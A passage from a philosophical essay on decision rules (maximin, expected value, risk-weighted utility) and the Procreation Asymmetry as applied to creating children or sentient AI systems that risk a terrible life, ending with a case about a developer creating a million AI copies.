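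This account suits Häyry's argument rather well. Some people have terrible lives because of illness, violence or accident, and one more such life would not need the special explanation that a wrong test result would. A terrible life would then be a realistic possibility for nearly every child, however low the odds, even if good test results meant that a couple could disregard one particular disease.

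Smith's theory does not support Häyry's next step, though. After setting the abnormal outcomes aside, Smith weighs the remaining ones by their probabilities. He also permits a chooser to count every outcome, abnormal or not, and use ordinary expected utility.

Lundgren and Stefánsson object to ever ignoring small risks. Suppose two options are equally good except in one very unlikely state, where the second is worse. Someone who ignores that state will regard them as equal, although the first is never worse and might be better. Smith proposes using expected utility to break such ties. Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that Smith's theory lets people ignore dangers they could easily prevent, as well as the most extreme dangers.

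Smith thinks people are sometimes right to ignore extreme dangers. He imagines someone choosing between two grocery shops when the road to one passes diplomatic buildings. Taking that road slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which might wreck urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. If the shopper counts this possibility, it is so bad that it could outweigh prices and distance, which should decide the choice.

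For a developer, the objection about minor precautions is harder to dismiss. Suppose a small design change would remove a remote risk of misery. If the change has any drawback, the options aren't tied, so Smith's tie-breaker does not apply, and a developer who ignores the risk will leave the change out.

### Rules between maximin and expected value

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives for giving special attention to bad outcomes. One is a lack of precise probabilities, which leads some people to decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. Someone can act on either motive without going as far as maximin.

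Hurwicz's criterion, one of four standard criteria for choice without probabilities in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021), is a compromise rule that weighs the best outcome against the worst. Under this rule, creating the being scores above 0 only if the worst case gets a weight below 1.96%. Equal weights give a score of −490. The rule's weakness is that no fact about the being could show whether the worst case should get a weight of 1% or 50%.

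A rule that uses a range of probabilities makes better use of evidence. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where a chooser knows only that a probability lies between two limits. Those limits are sometimes enough to tell whether creation has a positive or negative expected value. It is positive if the whole range lies below 1.96% and negative if the whole range lies above it.

Suppose instead that the chance of a terrible life is between 0.5% and 5%. The expected value of creating the being is then between +14.9 and −31. A cautious chooser can apply maximin to these expected values, comparing options by their lowest possible expected value. Since −31 is worse than 0, she doesn't create the being. But if research narrowed the range to between 0.5% and 1.5%, the lowest expected value would be +4.7 and she would go ahead. Evidence that a terrible life is improbable can therefore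 change her decision, which it could never do under plain maximin. The rule's weakness is that the decision depends entirely on the upper limit of the probability range, which a nervous chooser can always set higher.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) proposes a rule for people who can assign probabilities to outcomes but care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about securing good ones. Buchak illustrates it with a choice between music school, which offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and law school, which offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1. Failure in either is worth 0. Music school has slightly higher expected utility (1 versus 0.99), but Buchak thinks a person may still reasonably prefer law school, since they have only one life in which to succeed or fail.

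Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that a better outcome would bring. It weights this improvement by a function r of its probability p, where expected utility would use p itself. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of a good outcome that is less than certain. Law school then scores about 0.98 and music school only 0.1. For the being with a 99% chance of a good life:

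Risk-weighted value = −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,020 ≈ −0.3

| Rule | Value of creating the being | When creation beats 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +9.8 | chance of a terrible life below 1.96% |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | −0.3 | chance of a terrible life below 0.985% |
| Maximin over a range of 0.5% to 5% | −31 | upper limit of the range below 1.96% |
| Hurwicz, with equal weights | −490 | weight on the worst case below 1.96% |
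| Maximin | −1,000 | only if a terrible life is impossible |

The −0.3 is close to a tie, and raising the value of the good life from 20 to 21 would reverse the verdict. It matters more that this degree of caution halves the highest risk a chooser may accept, while maximin reduces it to zero.

Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are when choosing for themselves. When we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, she says, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why caution should be the default. Still, the example is persuasive, and parents and developers are choosing for someone whose attitude they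 can't know.

Even so, Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well. She suggests, very tentatively, that the limit of reasonable caution is to care about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Using p to the power 2.5 comes close to that. Creating the being then has a value of about −5.3, so someone this cautious would reject a 1% risk of a terrible life. They would accept a risk below roughly 0.8%, such as 0.5%. However, she developed her principle for future people affected by climate policy, and applying it to a being who will exist only if the chooser takes the gamble is a further step.

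Buchak also notes that attitudes to risk matter most in one-off choices, because repeating a gamble makes the overall result more predictable. If a developer made a million copies of an AI system and their fates were independent, their average welfare would almost certainly be close to +9.8, so a cautious developer who looked only at the total would go ahead. If the copies all shared one fate, the same developer would face a single gamble worth about −0.3 per copy and would decline. But each copy faces a 1% chance of misery either way, so a developer who chose cautiously on behalf of each copy would decline in both cases.

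## Does not creating a being harm no one?

Besides maximin, Häyry relies on the claim that not creating a being harms no one, and most people accept something close to it. They think it would be wrong to create a being who was certain to be miserable, but not wrong to leave a happy one uncreated, setting aside the effects on everyone who will exist either way, such as the would-be parents. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the Procreation Asymmetry.

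The usual explanation is that creating a miserable being harms that being, while not creating a happy one harms nobody, because nobody exists to be harmed. This explanation works fairly well when the choice is between creating one being and creating none, but it has problems when there are more options.

### Narveson's argument from duties

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Jan Narveson with first formulating the two judgements. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answered the common objection that utilitarianism obliges people to have as many children as possible so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. He replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible. On his reading, this means that if a person exists, they should be as happy as possible, and it doesn't follow that there should be more people.

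Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because he is going to annex a Martian city full of extremely happy people. The average will go up, but no present Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks a couple make the same mistake if they expect to increase the general happiness just by having a happy child. The child isn't happier than it was before birth, and nobody else has to be happier either. Decades later, Narveson summed up his point as a commitment to making people happy, not to making happy people.

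By the same reasoning, birth can't make a child unhappier than it was before. Narveson accepts this, so he can't say that giving birth to a miserable child inflicts the misery. He argues instead from what it takes to break a duty. A childless couple can't break a duty to reduce suffering on their child's account, because they have no child. They do break it if they have a child with a painful hereditary disease that nobody can relieve, because the child suffers and they could have prevented it. Remaining childless doesn't break a duty to make people happy either, since it leaves nobody less happy than they might have been. Narveson compares this to promising. We ought to keep our promises, but we needn't make as many as possible.

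Narveson's argument depends on how one words the duties. If the duty is to produce as much happiness as one can, a couple could break it by staying childless. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy beings, and Narveson dismisses that preference as a matter of taste. Narveson shows that the Asymmetry follows if all duties are owed to particular people, but he doesn't show that all duties are owed in this way.

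Narveson also noticed that almost any parent would break a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, since one can foresee that most children will fall short of that. He took this as a reason to deny that there is such a duty.

### Comparative and existential harm

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, located the wrong of creating a miserable person in the real misery of an actual person, not in a threat to a merely possible one. Later writers have put much the same thought in terms of harm. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, a working paper, distinguishes two kinds:

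- An option results in comparative harm to a being who would exist under it and would be better off under an alternative in which the being also exists.
- An option results in existential harm to a being who would have a life below zero under it and would not exist under some alternative.

Suppose a chooser could either not create Anne or create her with a life at −10 or +10. Living at −10 is an existential harm relative to never existing and a comparative harm relative to living at +10. Campbell writes that an option "results in" harm to include harm that the chooser merely allows, as when someone lets a child drown.

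McMahan (2009) points out in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* that harming someone ordinarily means leaving them worse off than they were or would have been. Existential harm is unusual because a new being has no earlier or alternative level of welfare. McMahan allows that a miserable life is bad for the one who lives it, but denies that it is worse for that being than never existing.

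If a bad life can be a harm in this looser sense, a good life can be a benefit in the same sense. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024) call it an existential benefit in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, an earlier version of Campbell's paper. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry must then explain why existential harms create duties and existential benefits don't. It isn't enough to say that nobody will exist to miss the benefit, because, as McMahan observes, if a couple decide against having a miserable child, there will also never be anyone for whom their decision was better.

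The best answer is probably Bennett's. We should ask of each option whether anyone would be badly off if the chooser took it. Creating the miserable child leaves an actual victim, but declining to create the happy one doesn't. This answer is coherent, though it comes close to restating the Asymmetry.

McMahan's other difficulty concerns the good and bad within a single life. Suppose a life contains 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. If the pain counts against creating the life and the pleasure doesn't count in favor, there is a reason against having any child who will ever suffer, and only benefits to other people could outweigh that reason. To avoid this result, defenders of the Asymmetry need the pleasure to cancel the pain while the remaining 20 units give no reason to create the life. McMahan finds this "strikingly ad hoc" and admits that he can't explain it.

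Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a framework that would allow it. Suffering in a life gives a "requiring" reason not to create it, which can make creation wrong. Happiness gives only a "permitting" reason, which can make creation acceptable without making it a duty. This describes the pattern more precisely, but a critic can still ask why happiness should give only the weaker kind of reason. Aaron's explanation is blunter, that there are moral reasons to prevent the bad and none to promote the good. That works if "the bad" means a bad life, but if it means every bad thing in a life, McMahan's reason against having children applies again.

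### From permission to prohibition

The claim that non-creation harms no one permits a couple not to have a child, but doesn't forbid them to have one. Creating a child would also harm no one if the child was certain to live at +20 and the couple had no way of giving that child a better life. A theory based on harm alone permits both choices, so an antinatalist needs a further premise. Häyry adds maximin, while theorists such as Thomas look for other ways to extend the Asymmetry to uncertain lives (*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, 2019).

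The philosopher David Benatar adds a stronger asymmetry. As Magnusson reports it, Benatar claims that the absence of harm is good even if nobody enjoys it, but that the absence of a benefit is bad only if it deprives someone. On this view, never existing is better than a delightful life that includes one pinprick, because the absence of the pinprick is good and the absence of the delights is not bad, since nobody is deprived of them.

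Benatar's argument implies that coming into existence is, in Pearson's words, "inevitably (though not necessarily) a harm". A life with no pain would be an exception, but nobody has one. The argument does not depend on maximin or uncertainty, because it would also rule out creating a being certain to live at +20.

Magnusson says that most critics have rejected the argument, and sorts their objections into three groups. Some critics, including McMahan, accuse Benatar of switching between two kinds of value. The absence of pain can't be good for a being who never exists, so Benatar must mean that it makes the world better. But by that standard, the absence of a happy life makes the world worse, as McMahan holds. If Benatar instead asks what is good or bad for the uncreated being, neither absence is good or bad. He gets his asymmetry only by judging pain by the first standard and pleasure by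 the second. He could insist that the absence of pain makes the world better while the absence of pleasure doesn't make it worse, but then he would be assuming what he needs to establish.

Other critics call Benatar's asymmetry unmotivated. It would explain why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones, but Narveson explains the same thing without implying that a pinprick makes an otherwise delightful life a harm. Magnusson is among those who think the claim is incoherent. Benatar needs to explain how existing can be worse for someone than never existing, when no one can be in the condition of never existing.

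### Does non-existence have a value of zero?

Häyry's comparison needs a similar account, because neither harming nor benefiting anyone is different from having a value of zero. McMahan calls it a "strained proposal" to treat non-existence before birth as equal to a neutral life. Campbell's tables give non-existence its own symbol, Ω, instead of 0.

If we replace the 0 in the non-creation row with a blank, the maximin argument no longer works, because a life at −1,000 is neither better nor worse than a blank. The expected value argument doesn't work either, because +9.8 isn't more than a blank. Both arguments need some way to compare a life with no life.

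One way to give non-creation a value of 0 is to measure how good the whole outcome is, rather than how well the being fares. If nobody comes into existence, the outcome gains and loses nothing, so 0 is a natural value for it. A life at −1,000 makes the outcome worse, and maximin again forbids creation. But a life at +20 makes the outcome better, so if Häyry keeps his zero this way, he has to accept that a couple who decline to have a happy child pass up something of value.

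The table could instead list harms, with the terrible life counting as 1,000 units of harm and every other cell as none. This suits the no-harm claim, but maximin is then no longer needed to reject creation, because creation does worse even by expected value (an expected harm of 10, compared with 0 for not creating). It also leaves the happy life out of the calculation, which is what Häyry's opponents object to.

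A better repair starts from Häyry's assumption, in *The rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome revisited*, that some people would prefer non-existence to their own lives. Such preferences can supply a ranking, which is all maximin needs. A person at −1,000 might rank never having existed above her life, while a person at +20 would probably rank it below. Non-existence then falls between the two lives without having a welfare level, and maximin forbids creation. This assumes people can make sense of preferring never to have existed, and many seem able to. Expected value needs more than a ranking, so this repair doesn't help anyone who wants to use it.

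### Anne and Bob

In a working paper, Campbell tests whether anyone can turn the no-harm claim into a general theory. He calls a theory a harm-avoidance theory if it accepts Harmless Permission, the principle that an option is permissible if it results in neither comparative nor existential harm. The principle covers only choices in which nothing matters except how many people exist, who they are and how well off they are.

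Campbell also sets aside choices between creating different people. If a couple could have either Bob at 1 or Carl at 10, having Bob would harm nobody, because Bob could not have lived at 10. Many people still think having Bob would be wrong. Some harm-avoidance theorists accept that either choice is permissible, and others add a separate rule for such cases, so Campbell doesn't count this problem against their theories.

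On the simplest harm-avoidance theory, the chooser should minimise total harm. A person's harm is the gap between her welfare and the highest welfare she has under any option. If she could have been left uncreated and her life would not be above zero under any option, her harm is how far her life falls below zero. This theory implies the Asymmetry, but it has a strange result in a case that Campbell adapts from Jacob Ross. A dash means that the person never exists.

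| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne alone | 1 | – | 9 (to Anne) |
| Equal lives | 10 | 10 | 990 (to Bob) |
| Bob favoured | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 (to Anne) |

Minimising harm requires the chooser to leave Anne as the only person, with a welfare of 1. This is worse for Anne than the equal lives, and nobody gains, since Bob is never created although his life would have been good. The theory forbids the equal lives because Bob could have had 1,000 instead of 10, even though giving him 1,000 would have ruined Anne's life. The philosopher Joe Horton calls Bob's complaint a "backfiring objection", because the only way to satisfy it without harming Anne even more is not to create Bob, which he would presumably not want.

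The verdict also depends on whether the chooser could favour Bob. If not, the equal lives would harm nobody and the theory would require them. Adding the option to favour Bob makes the equal lives wrong, even though that option is terrible and nobody should choose it. This is very close to the consequence that led Narveson to reject a duty to make everyone as happy as possible.

### The repairs by McDermott and Horton

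In *Harms and objections*, McDermott (2019) finds it unacceptable for a theory to forbid creating happy people merely because some could have been happier at others' expense. Instead of totalling harm, McDermott and Horton each treat an option as permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it.

In McDermott's version, as Campbell states it, a person can reasonably object to an option if another option would be better for her and result in less total harm. Bob can't object to the equal lives, because favouring him would raise total harm from 990 to 2,010, so the equal lives are permissible. Anne also can't object to living alone at 1, because the equal lives would raise total harm from 9 to 990. McDermott's theory therefore permits that option too, which is odd but much better than requiring it.

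Horton's test is more demanding. A person who exists and has not consented can reasonably object to an option if some alternative meets four conditions:

1. It is better for her.
2. It gives more total welfare to the people who exist under the option she objects to.
3. It contains more total welfare overall.
4. Nobody can reasonably object to it.

For the second condition, Horton assigns zero welfare to anyone missing from the alternative, so he needs a value for non-existence just as Häyry does. In the case of Anne and Bob, his theory permits only the equal lives, which is the answer most people would want. Bob can't object to the equal lives, because they total 20 and favouring him would reduce the total to −1,000. Anne can object to both of the other options.

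Campbell then changes the numbers so that one person will have a bad life unless the chooser also creates someone else.

| Option | Ella | Fred | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella alone | −9 | – | 10 (to Ella) |
| Equal lives | 1 | 1 | 999 (to Fred) |
| Fred favoured | −10 | 1,000 | 11 (to Ella) |

The equal lives are both good, but if Ella is left alone, the only person who exists is miserable. Both theories permit leaving her alone. On McDermott's test, Ella can't object, because the equal lives would be better for her but would raise the total harm from 10 to 999.

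His test does worse than Campbell reports. Fred can object to the equal lives, since favouring him reduces the total harm to 11. Ella can object to favouring Fred, since leaving her alone is slightly better for her and reduces the total harm to 10. The theory then requires the miserable life, because it is the only permissible option.

Horton's theory goes wrong for a different reason. Nobody can object to favouring Fred, because that option's total welfare of 990 is far above that of the alternatives. Fred can therefore object to the equal lives, so they fail Horton's fourth condition, and Ella can't appeal to them when she objects to living alone at −9. Horton's theory permits both options in which Ella is miserable and forbids the one in which everybody has a good life. Thornley (2023) had already argued, in *The procreation asymmetry, improvable-life avoidance and impairable-life acceptance*,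 that Horton's theory has an especially acute form of the problem that Bob's case illustrates.

### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer theory might seem likely to avoid these results, but Campbell argues that every harm-avoidance theory must violate at least one of four principles:

- Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition. Suppose everyone who exists under one option has a life below zero. It is wrong to choose that option if another would make all of those people better off, create some further people, and give everyone an equally good life.
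- Less-Improvable Life Acceptance. Suppose one option harms at most one person, who would be even worse off under a second option. If the second option isn't required when these are the only two, adding other options doesn't make it required.
- Limit Permissible Harm. An option is wrong if it harms vastly more people than the alternatives do, and harms each of them vastly more.
- No Dilemmas. In cases like Ella's, at least one option is permissible.

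The proof uses Ella's case but replaces the one Fred with many. Each Fred has a life at 1 if the chooser picks the equal lives and at 1,000 if the chooser favours the Freds.

The first case has only two options: leaving Ella alone at −9, or favouring the Freds, with Ella at −10. Ella exists either way and is better off at −9, so leaving her alone harms nobody. It is therefore permissible by Harmless Permission, so favouring the Freds is not required.

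When the equal lives are also an option, leaving Ella alone harms her, because she could have lived at 1, but she would still be worse off if the chooser favoured the Freds. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, favouring the Freds is still not required, so it can't be the only permissible option. By No Dilemmas, at least one option is permissible. It follows that at least one of the other two options, leaving Ella alone or choosing the equal lives, is permissible.

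Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition rules out leaving Ella alone. Limit Permissible Harm rules out the equal lives if there are enough Freds and they could have been well enough off, because each Fred has a far worse life than he could have had and the other options harm only Ella. So neither option is permissible after all, which is a contradiction. Campbell's general proof follows the same steps, with variables in place of the particular welfare levels.

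Campbell's formal statement of Limit Permissible Harm has a gap. He says that for any set of options there are thresholds for the extra number of people harmed and the extra harm to each, and that an option exceeding both is wrong. Taken literally, this allows the thresholds for each set to be too high for any option in it to exceed, in which case the principle would forbid nothing. The proof needs thresholds that stay fixed as the number of Freds and their possible welfare increase. Campbell presumably intends this, and the argument works with that correction, but the corrected principle is stronger than the "quite weak" condition he describes.

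### What a defender could give up

Campbell thinks that rejecting No Dilemmas is the least promising response. In a dilemma, no requirement overrides the others, but he thinks the reason against leaving Ella alone is the strongest one here. He thinks the next worst response is to permit Ella's needless misery. Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level, has similar implications, which critics consider a serious flaw. Permitting such misery would be especially strange for someone who opposes creating beings because they might be miserable.

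If we give up Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, adding the equal lives could create a duty to favour the Freds, even though this is worse for Ella than leaving her alone. Campbell considers a defence of this result that builds on Pummer's distinction. On this defence, there are strong reasons against both options that leave Ella miserable, but the Freds' happiness might neutralise the reason against favouring them and so make that option a duty.

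He tests this defence with another case. A chooser can leave Georgia at 100 and create nobody, leave her at 100 and create Irving at 1,000, or raise her to 101 and create Hank at −1,000. Creating Hank would clearly be wrong. Both of the other options leave Georgia one point worse off than she could have been, and on the proposed defence Irving's happiness would neutralise the reason against creating him. The chooser would then have a duty to create Irving, which contradicts the Asymmetry. A defender could limit the Asymmetry to choices with exactly two options, but it is hard to see why Irving's happiness should matter only when creating Hank is also an option.

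That leaves Limit Permissible Harm. Its defender could give absolute priority to people who will exist whatever the chooser does, as long as everyone else would have a good life. The chooser would then have to choose the equal lives, however many Freds there were. This has some appeal, since a Fred who lives at 1 has a life worth living and would not have existed if the chooser had left Ella alone.

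Absolute priority is very hard to accept in other cases, though. Suppose Josie could live alone at 100, live at 101 alongside a crowd of people at 1, or live at 99 alongside the same people at 99. The defender would have to require the option with Josie at 101, which spares her a loss of two points but leaves everyone else 98 points worse off. Making the priority very strong but not absolute doesn't help, because a large enough crowd of Freds would outweigh it. Even so, this is probably the easiest of the four principles to give up, since the people it disadvantages would at least have good lives.

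A defender might instead abandon Harmless Permission. Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin argue that being in pain is a harm in itself, whatever the alternatives. On that view, Ella suffers a harm at −9 even if her only alternative is −10, so leaving her alone isn't harmless. But Campbell points out that the contradiction returns under any principle that doesn't require making a miserable person worse off to create happy people. Anyone who accepts the Asymmetry seems committed to such a principle, because if there is no duty to create happy people even when doing so makes no one worse off, there can hardly be a duty to create them when it makes Ella worse off.

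The theorem has less force against a couple deciding whether to have a child. They have no Ella to consider, and in the simplest version of their choice they have only two options. Harmless Permission gives them a consistent answer, which is that they may decline. The theorem still gives them a reason to doubt that avoiding harm is all that matters when creating people.

McMahan suggests a weaker asymmetry, on which harming matters more than benefiting but there is still some moral reason to create lives worth living. A couple could accept this view and still decline to have a child if their own wishes outweighed that reason. They could also agree that declining harms no one. But they would have to accept that the prospect of a good life for the child is some reason to have the child.

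## If non-creation harms no one, is any risk of a bad life too much?

The Procreation Asymmetry is usually stated for lives whose quality the chooser knows in advance, but parents and developers never know this. Extending the Asymmetry to lives of uncertain quality can lead to the same ban on creation that Häyry reached, without using maximin.

### Vetter's table

Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, started from Narveson's defence of the judgements that there is no duty to have a child who would be happy and that there is a duty not to have one who would be unhappy. Narveson had inferred that a couple who can't foresee unhappiness for the child or trouble for others have no duty either way. Vetter disagreed, and set out the choice as a table of duties.

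| Option | Child would be happy | Child would be unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Have the child | No duty fulfilled or broken | Duty broken |
| Don't have the child | No duty fulfilled or broken | Duty fulfilled |

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Having a child and not having one tie if the child would be happy, but not having one does better if the child would be unhappy. Not having a child therefore dominates, and since nobody can rule out that a child will be unhappy, Vetter concluded that it is always morally preferable not to have one. He accepted this conclusion as far as the child's welfare is concerned, and still recommended not having children after taking the parents' welfare into account.

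Dominance is much less contentious than maximin. People who choose by expected value accept it, because an option that never does worse and has some chance of doing better has a higher expected value. So anyone who rejects Häyry's argument for ignoring probabilities needs a different objection to Vetter's.

The tie in the happy column is the place to object. The table lists only duties, so it leaves out the child's happiness. The same table fits the drive taken purely for pleasure, which was a problem for Häyry's moral charge, because the driver breaks a duty only if she hits someone. Staying at home dominates, yet the drive seems permissible. The natural explanation is that her enjoyment counts for something even though she has no duty to enjoy herself. Vetter could accept this about the driver, who already exists, but he would then need to explain why a child's happiness can't count in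 the same way.

### Minimising expected harm

The same ban follows from the simplest harm-avoidance theory, which requires minimising total harm. Thomas considers extending this theory to uncertain choices in the obvious way, by minimising expected harm. For the being with a 1% chance of a life at −1,000, creation has an expected harm of 10 and non-creation has none, so creation is wrong under this theory.

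Lowering the risk of a bad life doesn't solve the problem. In Thomas's example, Eve will live at 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and at −1 if it lands on its edge. If the chance of the edge is one in a million, her expected harm is a millionth of a unit, which is still more than zero. Raising the 100 to 100 million makes no difference, because the rule gives no weight to the good lives. Thomas calls the result a radical and unwanted form of antinatalism. McDermott's suggestion to measure harm against a person's expected welfare under the alternative doesn't avoid this result, because Eve at −1 still falls short of the 0 that the theory assigns to her non-existence.

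Minimising expected harm differs from maximin in other choices. It uses probabilities, so unlike maximin it treats a smaller risk of a terrible life as better than a larger one. It also counts harm to people who already exist. If childlessness would reduce a couple's combined welfare by 11 units, that harm exceeds the expected harm of 10 from having the child, so the rule favours having the child. Maximin would still rule it out, because the worst possible outcome is −1,000.

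Any large generation will almost certainly include some people with miserable lives. *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?* (Sikora, 1978) considers the ethics of creating people at this scale. If miserable lives count against creating a generation and happy lives count for nothing, then, leaving aside effects on people already alive, it would be wrong to create another generation at all. In Thomas's smaller example, the chooser can either create Eve and Cain at welfare level 10 along with Abel at −1, or create nobody. Minimising harm requires creating nobody.

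McMahan raised the same problem about the pains within a single happy life, which would make procreation an "essentially selfish activity" unless the pleasures cancelled them. But cancelling pains within a life doesn't settle the question of risk, because the +20 and the −1,000 are alternative lives for one being. If it lives at −1,000, it gets nothing from the happy life it might have had. Anyone who wants to permit risky creation therefore needs a further argument that the chance of a happy life can make up for the risk of a bad one.

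### Judging by the being's own prospects

One such argument is that we should judge the choice ex ante, by the being's prospects, rather than ex post, by how its life turns out. Thomas states a version called the Expectational Asymmetry, on which it is wrong to create people whose lives would all be bad in expectation, and permissible but not required to create people whose lives would all be good in expectation. The being in the example has a prospect worth +9.8, so the chooser may create it or decline. Creation becomes wrong once the risk passes 1.96%. This threshold is the same as under expected value, but there is never a duty to create, however good the prospect.

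The ex ante defence permits creation at a risk most people would find tolerable, but it is a weaker justification to give the being who ends up at −1,000. The chooser can tell this being that the gamble was a good one for her. A surgeon can say the same to a patient injured by a promising operation, but the patient would also have lost something if the surgeon had refused to operate. According to the Asymmetry, a being who was never created would have lost nothing. The defence therefore has to hold that a good prospect is enough to justify a gamble even when the being would have lost nothing had the chooser declined it. That position is coherent, but someone who finds the no-harm claim compelling has a reason to resist it.

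Harm is also hard to define ex ante. Suppose Adam exists whatever happens. Under one option, Adam and Eve both exist with welfare 10. Under another, Adam has welfare 15, and Eve exists, also with welfare 15, only if a coin lands on its edge. If we count non-existence as zero when calculating Eve's expected welfare, she loses almost 10 under the second option. Adam gains only 5, so choosing that option would be wrong. Yet the Asymmetry permits not creating Eve, even when this doesn't benefit Adam. As Thomas says, it is hard to believe that making her existence impossible is permissible but making it extremely unlikely, to Adam's benefit, is wrong.

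If we instead look only at the states in which Eve exists, our definition can favor guaranteeing her a miserable life. Suppose that under one option she would certainly live at −10, and under the other she would exist only if the coin landed on its edge, in which case she would live at −11. The definition favors the first option because −10 is better than −11.

Neither problem arises if the chooser can either create a being or make certain that it never exists. Real choices often don't offer that certainty. Contraception sometimes fails, so a couple who use it may still have a small chance of creating a child.

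### Letting good lives offset bad ones

Another way to avoid the ban is to give happiness a limited role. Thomas's slogan is that a good life can offset, but not outweigh, the harm of a bad one. Pummer, whose permitting reasons work in much the same way, presents them partly as a way to avoid implausible forms of antinatalism. In the example, misery contributes an expected 10 units against creation. The good life's expected 19.8 units more than offset this, but the surplus of 9.8 does not make creation a duty.

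McMahan suspects that it takes more than an equal amount of happiness to offset a given amount of misery. Most people think it wrong to harm someone deliberately, without his consent, as a means of giving him a benefit of the same size. If happiness offset only half its own amount of misery, the good life would offset 9.9 of the 10 units of misery, and creation would be narrowly wrong. The highest acceptable risk would fall from 1.96% to 0.99%. With a discount like this, the defender can be cautious without banning every risk. But McMahan gives no figure for the discount, and it is hard to see how to determine one.

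McMahan (2012) defends a weaker asymmetry in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*. He argues that creating someone with a good life benefits that person, and that there is a moral reason to confer this benefit. If so, the happy column of Vetter's table isn't a tie, and the dominance argument fails. Accepting this view means giving up half of the original Asymmetry, the claim that there is no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good.

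So far the happiness and the misery have belonged to the same being's prospects. It seems much worse to offset one being's misery with another's happiness. Thomas argues that it is difficult to accept the first kind of offsetting and refuse the other. Take three beings and, adapting Thomas's example slightly, three equally likely states:

| Being | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
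| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Ann, Bea and Cat each have an expected welfare of about +6.3, so the Expectational Asymmetry permits creating all three. But one of them will have a bad life whatever happens. In the earlier case, Eve and Cain are certain to live at 10 and Abel is certain to live at −1. If the chooser doesn't know which of Ann, Bea and Cat is Abel, the table describes that choice too. Anyone who permits creating Ann, Bea and Cat is therefore under pressure to permit creating Eve, Cain and Abel, even though Abel is sure to have a bad life.

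Thomas builds this into a theory with two general principles. Personwise Supervenience requires two choices to get the same verdict if each person has the same probability, in both, of each combination of welfare levels across the options. Statewise Supervenience requires the same verdict if, in every state, the same number of people would get each combination in both choices. Together, the principles reduce any uncertain choice to one without uncertainty, or to one that affects a single person.

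The principles imply that the Expectational Asymmetry is true if and only if a Group-Level Asymmetry is true. On the Group-Level Asymmetry, it is permissible but not required to create a group whose lives will certainly be good on average. The principles don't by themselves favour having children, since they are compatible with both minimising harm and maximising expected total welfare.

This is fairly easy to accept because Abel's life is only slightly bad. Suppose instead that a chooser could create a hundred beings, 99 at +20 and one at −1,000, and that she knows in advance which one will have the bad life. Their average is +9.8, so the Group-Level Asymmetry permits creating them. Many people who would accept a 1% risk of such a life for their own child would refuse to create a being they know will have one, and they aren't obviously confused.

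They could reject one of Thomas's principles, or they could be more cautious about both choices. Thomas notes that aversion to risk in a single being's prospects corresponds to aversion to inequality within a group. The single prospect came to −0.3 under the cautious rule borrowed from Buchak, with r(p) = p². Applying the same weights to the hundred lives also gives −0.3 per being, so someone this cautious would decline both. But she would permit both if the bad lives were half as common, even though there would still be a known victim.

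If the happiness of new beings can justify creating others with bad lives, it might also justify making existing people worse off. Suppose Adam could live alone at welfare level 10, or live with Eve and Cain, with all three at level 9. Many theorists think it would be wrong to create Eve and Cain at Adam's expense. Thomas finds it puzzling that good lives could offset the harm of creating bad lives but not harm to existing people, but leaves the question open and develops versions of the theory for each answer.

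### A million beings

Whether we judge prospects or results matters most when one decision creates many beings. Suppose a developer can make a million copies of a sentient AI system, each facing the same odds as the single being.

If the copies' fates are independent, the number of miserable lives will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. If they share one fate, there is a 99% chance that no copy is miserable and a 1% chance that all one million are. The expected total welfare is 9.8 million in both cases (with a shared fate, 0.99 × 20 million − 0.01 × 1 billion).

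| Way of judging | Independent fates | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | +9.8 million | +9.8 million |
| Expected total harm | 10 million | 10 million |
| Each copy's own prospect | +9.8 | +9.8 |
| Worst possible total | −1 billion | −1 billion |
| Risk-weighted total, with r(p) = p² | +9.7 million | −0.3 million |
| Chance that at least one copy is miserable | almost 100% | 1% |

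Each of the top four ways of judging gives the same verdict in both cases. Expected total welfare favours creation, the Expectational Asymmetry permits it, and minimising expected harm forbids it. Maximin also forbids it in both cases, because a million independent fates could all go badly, though the odds against that are a number with two million zeros. A follower of maximin who ignored unrealistic outcomes and looked only at total welfare would permit independent fates but forbid a shared one.

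Personwise Supervenience requires the same verdict in both cases, since each copy has a 1% chance of misery either way. All of Thomas's theories must therefore treat the cases alike. A theory can distinguish them only if it takes into account how the lives turn out together, which is an ex post consideration.

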